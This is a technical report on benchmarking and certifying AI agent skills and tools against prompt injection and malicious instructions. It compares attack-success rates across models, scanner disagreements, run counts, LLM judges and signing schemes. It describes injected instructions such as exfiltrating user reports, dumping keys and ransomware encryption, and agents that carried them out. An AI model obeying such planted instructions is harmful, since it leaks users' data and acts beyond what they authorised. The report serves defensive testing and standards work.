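| Model | Minimal tools: succeeded | Minimal tools: blocked | Full harness: succeeded | Full harness: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 30 | 33 (Claude Code) | 56 |
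| Claude Haiku | 27 | 1 | 72 (Claude Code) | 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43 | 0 | 64 (Codex CLI) | 2 |
| Tencent HY3 Preview | 48 | 1 | – | – |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 55 | 0 | 54 (Codex CLI) | 2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 58 | 1 | – | – |
| GLM 5.1 | 73 | 10 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75 | 5 | – | – |

In the remaining tasks, the agent never reached the attack, or the record was unclear. The table omits two sets of OpenClaw runs. Zhuang and colleagues consider these runs unreliable, and the outcomes add up to 100 for only 91 tasks. Haiku's first result is also weak, because 56 of its runs with minimal tools were inconclusive.

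Even so, a laboratory that failed a skill only after a completed attack would pass 74 of the 91 malicious skills if it used Sonnet 4.6 with minimal tools, and 16 if it used Kimi K2.6. If every harmless skill passed, a pass with Kimi would divide the odds that a skill is malicious by almost six, and a pass with Sonnet would divide them by about 1.2.

Such a laboratory would discard the information in the refusals. In Claude Code, Sonnet carried out or blocked 89 of the 91 attacks and refused none of the 50 harmless tasks. A tester who investigated every refusal would therefore have had a lead on almost all of the malicious skills. But a refusal alone should not fail a skill, because it is only a model's judgement, like the result of a static scan. A model that read AgentTrap's skills without running them flagged 80 of the malicious ones and two of the harmless ones.

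Zhuang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the standing instructions of an imaginary developer who had authorised all deletions in advance and disliked security warnings. In Claude Code, blocked attacks fell from 56 to 52, and successful ones from 33 to 31. They conclude that a user's settings materially change an agent's behaviour. However, they report no error bars and judged the new runs from a fuller record, so a change this small could easily be noise.

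*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark, shows a similar spread with cruder attacks. It inserted harmful instructions into 23 skills and ran each model in its developer's own harness. Some instructions were never legitimate, such as deleting every file or encrypting files for ransom. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5% of these, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini carried out 68.3%.

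Other instructions, such as backing up each document to an outside server, could be legitimate in some companies. The researchers therefore added a company policy that either allowed or forbade the action. GPT-5.2 followed 30.2% of these instructions without a policy and 6.5% when the policy forbade them. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 26.6% without a policy but only 1.4% when the policy allowed them, apparently because it mistook the permission for part of the attack. The exact figures are uncertain, since Haiku 4.5's rate without a policy is 41% in the text but 8.6% in the results table. But the experiment shows that laboratories need to keep the text around a skill the same, as well as the skill itself.

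Haiku's results also differ between the two benchmarks. It was the most resistant model in Skill-Inject's test of plainly harmful instructions, but it carried out 72 of the 91 attacks in AgentTrap, which used the same harness. The benchmarks may have tested different versions of Haiku, and many of AgentTrap's attacks are subtler. Even so, a laboratory could not rely on one benchmark's ranking to choose a suitably susceptible agent.

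A low attack rate can also mean that the agent is incompetent. Schmotz and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed the fewest harmful instructions, largely because the skill files were too long for it. It missed the legitimate instructions as well. A tester should check that the agent can do the advertised task before treating its inaction as evidence.

### How many runs are enough

Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance. If a harmful effect appears in any one run with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To make that chance at least 95%, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p when p is small.

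| Chance of harm in one run | Chance of seeing it in 5 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

Two competent laboratories can easily disagree by chance. Suppose both use the same agent and sandbox, run a skill five times each, and fail it if any run produces a violation. If the skill produces a violation in 10% of runs, each laboratory has a 41% chance of failing it, and they will reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time. With 29 runs each, they will disagree about 9% of the time.

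A standard can settle many of these disagreements by giving violations more weight than clean runs. One completed violation should outweigh any number of clean runs elsewhere, provided a log proves that it happened and that the skill caused it, because the clean runs show only that the harm does not happen every time.

If 29 runs produce no violation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that violations occur in less than 10% of runs. This does not mean that the skill is 95% likely to be safe. If a violation occurs in 5% of runs, a 29-run test would miss it almost a quarter of the time, and it would still do harm about 50 times in 1,000 uses. The result also applies only to the agent, requests, files and dates tested.

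A tester also cannot take p from a benchmark's average. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of its tasks in a single attempt. If it had the same chance of solving every task, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts. It actually solved 52.9%, because it succeeded at some tasks nearly every time and at others almost never. Skills probably vary in the same way, so extra runs help most with attacks that an agent follows occasionally.

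At SkillDetonate's average of 153 seconds per run, 29 runs would take about 74 minutes per skill. A registry could save time on the worst skills by stopping as soon as it confirmed a violation, but harmless skills would need all 29 runs. It might test every upload five times and reserve 29 runs for skills that handle credentials or money.

### Fixed indicators and LLM judges

Two laboratories with the same log can reach different verdicts if they interpret it differently. With a fixed indicator, such as a decoy key arriving at an outside server, the same log always gives the same verdict. An LLM judge, a language model used to judge whether the log shows a violation, is more flexible but less predictable.

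Each of the 155 cases in SkillSafetyBench has its own fixed check. In one case, the skill includes an instruction to attach a file of session data to the agent's answers, and a script looks for that exact data in the answer file. The check can be this precise because its author knew the attack in advance. A registry doesn't know what attack a new skill might contain, so it can apply only general indicators such as decoys, forbidden hosts and writes outside the permitted folders. These would miss a skill that includes an instruction to leave something out of the agent's summary, though an LLM judge might notice the problem.

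Jin and colleagues compared fixed checks with a model judge by having GPT-5.5 judge every case for three agents without seeing the checks' results. The verdicts agreed in 92.9% to 94.2% of cases. For GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, the checks found 69 successful attacks and the judge found 66, but they disagreed about 11 cases, so the judge must have rejected seven of the checks' findings and added four of its own. Replacing the checks with the judge would hardly change a benchmark's total, but about one in ten of the skills that failed the checks would pass.

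Zhuang and colleagues combine concrete evidence with an LLM judge in a way that a standard could copy. Evidence such as a changed file or a recorded network request takes priority. The judge handles cases that depend on meaning and must cite the passages that support its decision. If its confidence is low or logs are missing, the case counts as inconclusive.

If the judge stays the same, it may cause less variation than the agent. In AgentLens, about 60% of the variation between repeated runs came from whether the agent's work passed a formal check, and the rest came mainly from scores for quality and mistakes. Changing the judge is riskier, and Schmotz and colleagues warn that readers cannot directly compare two columns of their results, partly because different LLM judges scored them.

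### When each laboratory chooses its own model

A standard might fix the procedure and let each laboratory choose its model. Li and colleagues tested SkillSentry, which derives its tests from a skill's source, with different models. On SkillTrustBench, its F1 score ranged from 81.82% to 96.08%. If precision equalled recall in both cases, a laboratory using the weakest model would miss about 18% of harmful skills, and one using the strongest would miss about 4%. The range on MalSkillBench was narrower, from 89.57% to 96.43%.

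The average score was 93.57% when the same model generated the tests and judged the results, but 73.89% when one model generated the tests and another judged the results. Both averages combine F1 on two collections with recall on a third. The scores compare verdicts with the collections' labels, so the gap does not simply reflect a model agreeing with itself.

This is awkward for a standard, because an independent judge would normally be a useful safeguard. It also means a second laboratory might reach a different verdict from the same log just by using its own judge. Li and colleagues suggest that a judge fails when it interprets the skill's contract differently from the model that wrote the tests. If so, requiring both models to use a published contract would probably narrow the gap, but they did not test this.

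For now, a standard should restrict which models laboratories use to generate and judge tests. It could name the models, or admit any pair that scores above a threshold on a shared set of labelled skills. Laboratories would have to qualify the pair together, since two models that score well alone may do badly in combination.

### Choosing the reference agent

The test also needs a rule for choosing the agent that uses the skill. The simplest rule is for every laboratory to use the same reference agent, with the same model, harness and permissions. Results would be easy to compare, and if the model had downloadable weights, laboratories could store it with the sandbox image, where no provider's filter could affect it. But if the reference agent were as cautious as Sonnet 4.6, most of AgentTrap's attacks would pass the test because the agent would not carry them out. An attacker could also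 adjust a skill until the reference agent ignored its harmful instruction. Over time, the reference agent would also become less like the agents people use.

Testing a skill with a panel of agents can reveal harm that a single agent would miss. Suppose a tester has 15 runs to spend on a skill whose harmful instruction one agent never follows, another follows 10% of the time and a third follows 60% of the time. Fifteen runs with the first agent would find nothing, and 15 with the second would find the harm 79% of the time. Five runs with each would find it more than 99% of the time, and the tester would not need to know in advance which agent was susceptible. A panel also shows users of a particular agent how that agent behaved. However, each agent makes its own mistakes, so the tester also needs to run every agent without the skill. The results for an agent also go out of date when a developer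 updates its model.

A deliberately compliant agent would follow every instruction in a skill, including those an ordinary agent would refuse. Its result would depend more on the skill and less on the agent, which is what a registry needs. To limit false alarms, it should also obey the skill's conditions, unlike the branch-following agent that Ji and colleagues suggest. Its result would still overstate the danger to someone whose agent refuses most attacks. None of the agents in these studies was fully compliant, and even Kimi K2.6 carried out only 75 of AgentTrap's 91 attacks.

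A standard should probably use both a compliant agent and a panel of three or four common agents, and publish their results separately. The compliant agent would test whether following the skill leads to harm, and its result would decide the verdict. The panel would measure how often the harm occurs in practice. Until a suitable compliant agent exists, the panel should include at least one agent that carries out most of a shared set of known attacks, and testers should run further tests if any member refuses.

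### What a report has to disclose

Another laboratory can repeat a test only if it knows the whole set-up. Zhuang and colleagues publish a configuration record and the full logs with their results, and Jin and colleagues give exact versions of every harness and of the software that ran the containers. A report on a skill would need at least the following:

- the skill's hash, its contract, and the stored sandbox image
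- the exact model and harness versions, the run date, the temperature and any provider filters
- the permissions, system prompt, memory and other installed skills
- every user request, and how many runs the tester made with each one
- the number of violations, refusals, unfinished runs and clean runs, listed separately for each agent
- the fixed indicators, and the judge's model, instructions and cited evidence
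- the complete logs, including those of the runs without the skill
- the share of a common set of known attacks that the same agent carried out

Unfinished runs belong on the list because leaving them out can distort a comparison. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents' completion rates differed between set-ups, so a ranking based on completed runs can depend on which runs finished. Readers also need the share of known attacks that the agent carried out to judge a clean result, because a pass means little if that share is only a fifth.

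Even with full disclosure, a second laboratory may be unable to repeat a test, because a provider can withdraw a hosted model or change it without renaming it. The laboratory could still confirm a recorded violation by checking the original logs against the fixed indicators. To check a pass, it would need new runs with an agent that is still available, and the report would have to present them as a new test.

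## Existing test collections and why they disagree

A laboratory needs a set of attacks with labels it can trust to report what share of known attacks its agent carried out. Researchers and companies published several collections in 2026, but a scanner that finds most of the harmful skills in one can miss nearly all of those in another.

Scanners can give different results even for a simple skill. Trail of Bits wrote a test skill called csv-summarizer, which is described as summarising a table but also prints all environment variables, where programs often keep their keys. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), the documentation for its scanning program, includes sample output in which Cisco's scanner rates this skill safe, with no findings, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector reports two problems and recommends caution.

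### Three things called a benchmark

People use the word "benchmark" for three different things. A labelled collection contains skills already sorted into harmful and harmless, and measures how many of them a scanner classifies correctly. An agent task suite, such as AgentTrap, gives an agent work to do during an attack and scores how the agent copes. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), with 263 risky skills from public marketplaces, and *SkillHarm* (2026) also test agents. A vetting procedure scores a single unlabelled skill.

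A certifier would run a vetting procedure on each submission. It would need a labelled collection to measure how often the procedure is wrong, and an agent suite to choose the agent that uses the skills. A high attack rate in an agent suite means the agent is risky for its users, but it would make the agent more useful to a certifier looking for a compliant test agent.

### How MalSkillBench confirms its labels

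*MalSkillBench*, published in June 2026, has a labelled collection of 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The researchers generated 3,214 of the malicious skills, recovered 703 real ones from ClawHub and its mirrors, and took 27 from the test files of existing scanners.

The generated skills fill a grid of 108 cells, each combining a means of attack, a harmful behaviour and a place to hide it. Attacks in code have nine behaviours and four hiding places (36 cells), attacks in plain language have 15 and three (45 cells), and attacks split between the two have nine and three (27 cells). For each sample, a language model modified not to refuse was given a harmless skill to use as a disguise, along with examples from 3,026 malicious Python packages or 20,961 recorded prompt injections. The model then wrote the malicious skill and stated what evidence the attack should leave, such as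 a contacted address.

A coding agent then used the skill in a container for up to six minutes. The sample entered the collection if the logs contained the stated evidence or if a second model judged, with at least 0.7 confidence, that the expected behaviour had occurred. Otherwise the generator received an explanation and tried again, up to three times. 94.5% of the code attacks passed, as did 91.9% of the split attacks and 75.8% of the plain-language attacks. Labels on code attacks are therefore usually based on recorded events, and those on plain-language attacks mostly on a model's reading of the agent's answer. Two reviewers checked 300 generated samples and agreed with every label.

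This check removes attacks that an ordinary prompt did not trigger, unless the agent noticed them, so dormant skills, which wait for a date or a certain file, are probably scarce among the generated samples. A behavioural test could score well on this collection and still miss most dormant skills.

The other labels were not checked this way. Two reviewers confirmed the 703 real malicious skills by reading them. The researchers labelled the most downloaded skills on ClawHub as harmless, largely because they had passed ClawHub's screening.

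The researchers ran 12 scanner configurations on the collection, none of which was a behavioural test. The results for four of the configurations show how much the choice of skills matters.

| Scanner | All malicious skills detected | Real malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's A.I.G | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
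| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

VirusTotal recognises known malware, and 609 of the 703 real skills deliver malware. It caught 99.3% of those but only 9.1% of the real skills that steal credentials. It detected about 7% of the malicious entries that are not real skills. Its overall score therefore depends mainly on the share of real skills among the malicious entries. That share is 18%, and if it were half, the same scanner would score about 48%.

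The real skills are less varied than their number suggests, because two accounts published 569 of them. VirusTotal's very low false-positive rate is also doubtful, because ClawHub had been using VirusTotal's verdicts to block skills. A popular skill that VirusTotal flagged as malicious would probably not have remained on the site to enter the harmless set.

### SkillTrustBench and SkillVetBench

SkillTrustBench comes from Tencent's Zhuque Lab and a research group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. The lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* reports that the two teams started with 62,652 real skills, cleaned and balanced the sample, inserted attacks, and ended with 5,520 cases. They sort threats into nine categories by attack method. The ninth, insecure coding, covers honest mistakes such as a password left in a script. The collection also tests whether a scanner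 can distinguish suspicious skills from malicious ones.

SkillTrustBench deliberately includes harmless skills that look dangerous, such as system administration skills that need a shell and official installers that download a script and run it at once. A scanner that flags every dangerous-looking command will rightly do badly on these. But Tencent, which makes SkillTrustBench, also makes the scanner A.I.G, which now reports its findings in SkillTrustBench's nine categories, according to OpenClaw. A scanner designed around a collection's categories has an advantage on that collection, even if nobody intended it.

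SkillVetBench, the collection and method in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, is much smaller, with 78 skills described as confirmed malicious and 22 harmless ones. A language model first reads each skill, and an agent then runs only the skills that both this model and a marketplace scanner flagged.

SkillVetBench reports that it missed no malicious skill and flagged no harmless one. However, it counts "suspicious" as a detection, and its runs confirmed harm in only six of the 78 malicious skills. The reading stage is also unstable, flagging between 35% and 95% of skills as vulnerable depending on which of four models did the reading. If these figures describe the same 100 skills, the model that flagged 95% must have flagged at least 17 of the 22 harmless ones. The perfect result on harmless skills is also weak evidence that false alarms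 are rare, because a test that wrongly flags 12% of harmless skills would still have about a 6% chance of clearing all 22.

Some skills labelled malicious look merely vulnerable. One, xiaohongshu_mcp, passes users' text to a social network without checking it. When the tester gave the agent a hostile prompt, it scheduled ten repeating jobs in 29 seconds. This shows that an attacker could misuse the skill, but not that its author meant harm.

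Another case shows how the sandbox can determine a test's outcome. A skill called "update" is described as keeping other skills up to date. When asked for a routine version check, the agent tried to install an unrelated trading program and stopped only because it lacked administrator rights. A laboratory that gave its agent those rights would probably have recorded a completed installation.

### SkillTester and its public label

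SkillTester, which Wang and colleagues released in March 2026, is a vetting procedure with a public service. It scores a skill separately for usefulness and security. For usefulness, it runs each task with and without the skill. For security, each group of probes (abnormal behaviour, permission boundaries and sensitive data) is scored by the percentage that the skill passes, and the security score S is the plain average of the three:

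S = (s<sub>abnormal</sub> + s<sub>permission</sub> + s<sub>data</sub>) / 3

A score of 100 earns "Pass", a score from 80 to just under 100 earns "Caution", and anything lower earns "Risky". Suppose a tester writes ten probes per group for house-style, and one of them catches the upload of the report. The groups score 100, 100 and 90, so S is their average, 96.7, which earns "Caution". House-style could fail six of the ten data probes and still get "Caution", because the average of 100, 100 and 40 is 80. A certificate should not let good behaviour in other groups offset stolen data.

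The security probes also have no matching run without the skill, so a harmless skill can lose its "Pass" because the agent made a mistake. Each skill's probes are written from its own files, so two laboratories could write different probes for the same skill and publish different labels. Wang and colleagues describe exhaustive certification as out of scope and report no results on a labelled collection, so the accuracy of the labels is unknown. SkillTester is still the closest of these projects to what a certifier would run.

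### Tests for tools

MCPTox (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses real MCP servers to measure how vulnerable agents are to tool poisoning, in which an attacker puts instructions for the agent into a tool's description. A certifier could use the benchmark to choose a test agent, but it would not show whether a newly submitted mail tool copies messages to a stranger.

*Exposed by Design* tests 414 public MCP servers, which comes closer to vetting individual tools. However, a label for a remote tool goes out of date when the operator changes the tool, and a second laboratory could then get a different result even if the test is sound.

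### One scanner, three scores

Li and colleagues compared SkillSentry with seven scanner configurations on three collections. The table shows the share of harmful skills that SkillSentry and five of those configurations detected.

| Scanner | HarmfulSkillBench | SkillTrustBench | MalSkillBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector, static mode | 6.00% | 82.13% | 47.21% |
| SkillSpector, with a language model | 10.00% | 91.15% | 53.25% |
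| Cisco, default static mode | 2.50% | 79.13% | 44.68% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 5.00% | 97.03% | 96.15% |
| Skill Vetter, run in OpenClaw | 89.00% | 97.52% | 98.73% |
| SkillSentry | 99.50% | 96.12% | 94.74% |

The lowest scores come mostly from a different definition of harm. *HarmfulSkillBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues) counts a skill as harmful if its intended use breaks AI companies' usage policies. The person who installs the skill is the attacker, and the victim is someone else, such as the target of a fraud. A skill that gives medical advice without human review or a notice that the advice comes from AI can also count. To prevent misuse, the researchers released only the SKILL.md files, not the scripts. SkillSpector's static mode mainly looks for dangerous code and dependencies, so its 12 detections among 200 skills are little evidence of how well it protects the person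 installing a skill.

HarmfulSkillBench was built as an agent suite to measure whether models refuse harmful tasks. Li and colleagues reused it as a labelled collection, but it contains no harmless skills, so a scanner that flagged every skill would score 100%.

SkillSentry's own result of 99.5% on this collection is puzzling, because SkillSentry fails a skill only for effects outside its contract, and a skill that advertises help with fraud and provides it stays within its description. The result makes sense only if the agent deployer's policy, which also shapes the contract, forbade such uses.

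House-style, with its upload of the report, would probably get a different label in each collection.

| Collection | What counts as harmful | Likely label for house-style |
|---|---|---|
| HarmfulSkillBench | A purpose that breaks usage policies | Harmless, because formatting reports is allowed |
| SkillTrustBench | A listed method of attack, or insecure code | Malicious or suspicious, depending on how the labeller reads the upload |
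| MalSkillBench (generated part) | A listed behaviour that a run confirmed | Malicious if the agent uploads the report or recognises the attack, otherwise left out |
| SkillVetBench | One of seven kinds of weakness | Suspicious, or malicious if a run confirms the leak |

The source of the labels also matters. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skill versions from ClawHub. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills with a final ClawHub verdict of suspicious, but only 14 of the 206 with a verdict of malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206.

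This does not show that VirusTotal is far better at finding malicious skills, because the final verdict came from ClawScan, in which, according to OpenClaw, a model weighs the output of the same three scanners. If that model gives more weight to VirusTotal's alarms than to SkillSpector's, VirusTotal's results will match the verdict more often, whether or not they are right. Koc and colleagues present their work as a study of disagreement, and it would be a mistake to use those verdicts as ground truth for ranking the scanners.

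Two teams can also get different scores for the same scanner on the same collection. Tencent Zhuque Lab reports that Cisco's scanner flagged 24% of the harmless skills in SkillTrustBench, while Li and colleagues found that its three modes flagged between 30% and 54%. The teams may have used different models, versions or subsets, or only one may have counted "suspicious" as an alarm. Anyone publishing a score should therefore state the scanner's mode and model, and which of its verdicts count as alarms.

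Li and colleagues were testing their own method, SkillSentry, against its rivals, so their results call for caution. They knew how to set up SkillSentry well and had less reason to tune the others. However, Skill Vetter detected more of the harmful skills in MalSkillBench than SkillSentry did and had the better F1 score there (97.44% against 96.43%). Their results for Cisco on that collection are also close to those of the MalSkillBench team, which had no stake in SkillSentry (96.15% against the team's 92.7% with a language model, and 44.68% against 35.6% in static mode). The large gaps between collections are probably real, but an independent team should repeat the comparison before a registry uses it to choose a scanner.

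### What a 4% false-positive rate means in a registry

Suppose a registry held the 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues collected, including the 157 they confirmed as malicious. A test with SkillSentry's rates on SkillTrustBench (96.12% detection and 4.15% false positives) would produce the counts below. The earlier figure of 27 false alarms for every malicious skill caught comes from these counts.

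| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills in the registry | 157 | 98,223 | 98,380 |
| Flagged | 151 | 4,076 | about 4,230 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 94,147 | about 94,150 |

Where only 0.16% of skills are malicious, only 3.6% of the skills flagged by the same test would be malicious, compared with 96% in SkillTrustBench, where roughly half of all skills are malicious. The share of alarms that are correct is rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)), where π is the share of skills that are malicious, r is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. When π is one half, the malicious and harmless groups are equally large, so the result depends only on r and f. At 0.16%, there are so many more harmless skills than malicious ones that most alarms are false even when f is small.

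The count of 157 malicious skills is a lower bound, because the follow-up to that study suggests that about 3,850 more lay dormant. If that estimate is right and the test detects dormant skills equally well, it would raise about 7,770 alarms, half of them correct. The detection assumption is generous, since tests tend to miss dormant skills.

With 157 malicious skills, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.15% for half the alarms to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that a test's rate is below that, a laboratory would have to run it on about 2,000 harmless skills without a false alarm. MalSkillBench has enough harmless skills for this, but SkillVetBench has only 22.

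An F1 score can hide a high false-positive rate. In the MalSkillBench study, the tool Attention Tracker flagged all 7,944 skills, harmless and malicious alike, yet its F1 score was 66.4%, compared with 35.5% for VirusTotal. A registry that used Attention Tracker would have to block its whole catalogue. A standard should require testers to report the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately, and to calculate how many false alarms to expect in a registry of a stated size.

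### No shared behavioural test yet

A search on 7 October 2026 found no behavioural test suite that more than one registry had adopted. The search covered ClawHub's documentation more thoroughly than other registries', so it could have missed a private arrangement elsewhere.

The nearest thing to a shared test is OpenClaw's use of SkillTrustBench. When someone proposes a change to ClawHub's scanning set-up, the maintainers check it against a public subset of the collection. This can catch changes that make the scanners worse, and other registries could do the same. But it tests scanners that read files, and no step requires an agent to use the skill. ClawScan's default container isolates the scanners and the judging model.

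### Which tests should stay secret

Public tests let outsiders find mistakes. Yang and colleagues reduced the 157 malicious skills to 95, and Ji and colleagues reported that 81 of MalSkillBench's real skills did not reproduce in their sandbox. If either collection had been secret, outsiders would have had to trust the original labels.

Skill authors can also fit their work to a public test. ClawScan includes a profile that matches ClawHub's scanning set-up, so an attacker can scan a skill locally and rewrite it until it passes. Scanner developers can also tune a scanner to a public collection, even unintentionally, if they keep every change that raises the score. An earlier version of OpenClaw's program offered a portion of the ClawHub data labelled as held out for evaluation, but anyone could select it with a command, so it would not have stopped deliberate tuning.

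A standard could publish its rules and keep only the material that authors might exploit:

| Part of the test | Who can see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contract rules, monitors and verdict rules | Everyone | Authors need to know what they must not do |
| A practice collection with its labels and logs | Everyone | Outsiders can check labels, and laboratories can find faults in their set-up |
| The current scoring collection | An independent body and its auditors | Makers of scanners and tests cannot tune to it |
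| Decoys, requests and dates for a particular run | The laboratory, until the verdict | A skill cannot recognise the test |

The independent body could publish a hash of the secret collection before each round of testing and release the collection when the round ends, perhaps every six months. Anyone could then check that the collection was unaltered and dispute its labels. The released skills would join the practice collection, and new ones would replace them in the secret collection.

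The body should also keep all skills from one publisher or campaign on the same side of the split. Two accounts produced 81% of MalSkillBench's real skills, so a random split would put near copies of public skills into the secret set, and a scanner could recognise them without having learned anything general. About 200 malicious skills for each main type of attack would be enough to measure a detection rate of 95% to within three percentage points. One of those types should be skills that wait for a condition before attacking, because the MalSkillBench procedure tends to filter them out.

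### Rules from anti-malware testing

Antivirus makers had similar arguments about tests long before agent skills existed. In 2008, security companies and testing laboratories founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which writes rules for tests and leaves the testing to others. Its principles require testers to avoid endangering the public, take reasonable care to check that samples are correctly classified, and measure effectiveness in a balanced way. Under its later testing standard, the tester publishes a plan in advance, and the makers of the tested products can comment on it and dispute the results.

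Most of this would suit skills. Checking the samples, as required, would have exposed the disagreement over the 157 skills before others used them as ground truth. The duty not to endanger the public is harder to apply. Jiang and colleagues withheld their scripts for safety, so nobody else can run the complete skills. The MalSkillBench dataset is openly available, which helps other laboratories but also gives attackers thousands of examples. A testing body could lend complete malicious skills to approved laboratories and publish only the labels and logs until the round ends.

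An antivirus company that knows a test's date in advance can do little harm beyond preparing a special version, but the operator of a remote tool could make it behave well that day. A skills standard should therefore announce its method but not the time of each run, and let the skill's author dispute the evidence afterwards.

AMTSO's history also shows the risk of letting tested companies help write the rules. In 2018 the testing company NSS Labs sued AMTSO and several security vendors, alleging that they had conspired to restrict independent testing. NSS Labs later dropped the case, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. Skill testing already has the same overlap of roles. Tencent publishes both a scanner and a collection, and OpenClaw runs a registry, a scanning program and a dataset. These organisations have the data and experience that a standard needs, but none of them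 should control the secret collection or decide disputes about its labels.

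## Proposals for certifying skills and tools

Several organisations have proposed certificates for skills, tools or whole agents, but none of the proposals relies on a shared behavioural test. Users need to know what a certificate covers, who did the check, whether the checker ran anything, what a pass permits and who can withdraw the certificate.

Companies can already apply for Microsoft's review of MCP servers for its Copilot assistant, and for AIUC-1, a certificate for agent products. Most of the other schemes are drafts or research proposals.

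### What a signature proves

A certificate depends on a digital signature, which people often mistake for the security check itself. To sign a skill, a publisher computes a short code from the exact contents of its files and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the code, and verification fails if even one character in the files has changed. A valid signature proves that someone who held the private key signed exactly these files.

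A signature proves nothing about what the files do. The publisher of house-style could write the step that uploads the user's report and then sign the folder, and every copy would verify. Metere compares trusting a signed skill to assuming that a signed program contains no malware. The signature also doesn't cover code that a skill downloads later, or the code on a remote tool's server.

OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of the main security risks of skills, recommends that registries reject unsigned skills. It attributes 1,184 malicious skills in the ClawHavoc campaign to 12 publisher accounts. Earlier reports counted about 300 malicious skills. At the time, publishing on ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. A signature rule would not have kept the attackers out, because they could have created signing keys as easily as accounts. But it would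 have made established publishers harder to impersonate and allowed ClawHub to remove everything signed with one key at once.

The signature also has to cover the whole package. OWASP's sample code for verifying signatures reads a single file. If a registry copied that code and checked only SKILL.md, an attacker could replace a script in the same package and the signature would still verify.

### Metere's four levels

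Metere's scheme keeps the signature and adds a separate field that records how far somebody has verified the skill's behaviour. This verification level determines when the harness must stop and ask a person, but only for actions the harness cannot undo by itself, such as sending an email or making a payment.

| Level | What it rests on | When a person must approve an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
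| Unverified | Nothing (this is the default) | Every time |
| Declared | A signer whom the operator trusts has examined the skill and vouches that its effects stay within its declared capabilities | Only if the action is outside the declared list |
| Tested | The same declaration, plus a pass in an adversarial test | The same as for "declared", but the harness also ends the session if its log stops matching the observed effects |
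| Formal | A machine-checked proof that the skill stays within its declared capabilities | The same as for "tested" |

Metere calls the formal level aspirational. The operator (the person or company running the agent) sets the levels before a session starts, and the agent can't raise them. Metere prefers fixed levels to a continuous trust score because an agent might gradually raise a score through argument.

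The argument for levels is that people stop reading approval requests when they get too many. If a harness requires approval for every irreversible action of every skill, a busy user soon approves all of them. Sending fewer requests about verified skills leaves the user more attention for the remaining requests.

House-style shows how a bad declaration could be worse for the user than none. At the unverified level, the harness would stop before the upload and prompt the user to approve sending the report to the "layout validation service", giving them at least one chance to refuse. If the manifest listed the service's host and a careless reviewer signed it at the declared level, the report would be uploaded without a prompt.

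The levels also give publishers little reason to pay for a test. Skills at the tested level interrupt users as often as those at the declared level, so a publisher gets the same convenience by having a reviewer vouch for the skill. A standard could correct this by letting only tested skills upload data or spend money without approval.

Metere's rules for undeclared capabilities conflict as well. In one passage the harness refuses them, and in another it asks a person. A skill that tries to delete an unlisted file would fail under the first rule but might succeed under the second, so anyone writing a standard would have to choose one rule.

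### Matching the log to what happened

To reach the tested level, a skill has to satisfy a criterion that compares the harness's log with the world. The tester chooses a set of objects that the agent can change, such as a folder of files, and records their state before and after a run. D is the collection of changes between the two states. S is the collection of irreversible actions that the log records as approved and successfully executed. The tester reduces every entry in D and S to a pair, the operation and its target, and keeps repeated pairs. The run passes if the two collections of pairs are identical:

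pairs(D) = pairs(S)

Every change must have a matching approved action, and vice versa. Suppose the user lets house-style overwrite an old formatted copy of the quarterly report.

| What the script does | Change observed | Action in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the old copy with a correct one | Overwrite, copy | Overwrite, copy | Pass |
| Overwrites the original report instead | Overwrite, original | Overwrite, copy | Fail |
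| Overwrites the old copy and changes a sales figure | Overwrite, copy | Overwrite, copy | Pass |

The criterion detects the lost original because the target differs, but it misses the altered sales figure because the operation and target are what the user approved. Metere adds that the criterion cannot detect an agent that reads data and sends it out through a channel that neither the log nor the chosen objects cover.

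A run with an approved, harmless upload also fails if the chosen objects are only files on disk, because the upload appears in the log but changes none of those files. To avoid this, the tester would have to include the receiving service among the objects, which means running a mock service and inspecting what it received.

The criterion also doesn't test whether an approved action was a good idea. In Metere's main experiment, the harness automatically approved every irreversible request. A skill that asked to delete every file in the folder would have passed, because the log would have listed each deletion correctly. Metere describes the criterion as necessary but not sufficient for safety, and says it shows whether the approval gate worked. That description is fair, so a certifier would still have to compare the effects with a capability contract.

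Metere's results should be read the same way. The experiment covered 27 combinations of folder size, number of agents and number of rounds. The criterion raised no false alarms in 5,400 clean runs and missed no faults in 21,600 runs with a planted fault. But the planted faults were the four kinds that the definition rules out: an action without approval, a log entry for something that never happened, an approved action that silently failed, and an action on the wrong target. The runs therefore show that the software implements the definition.

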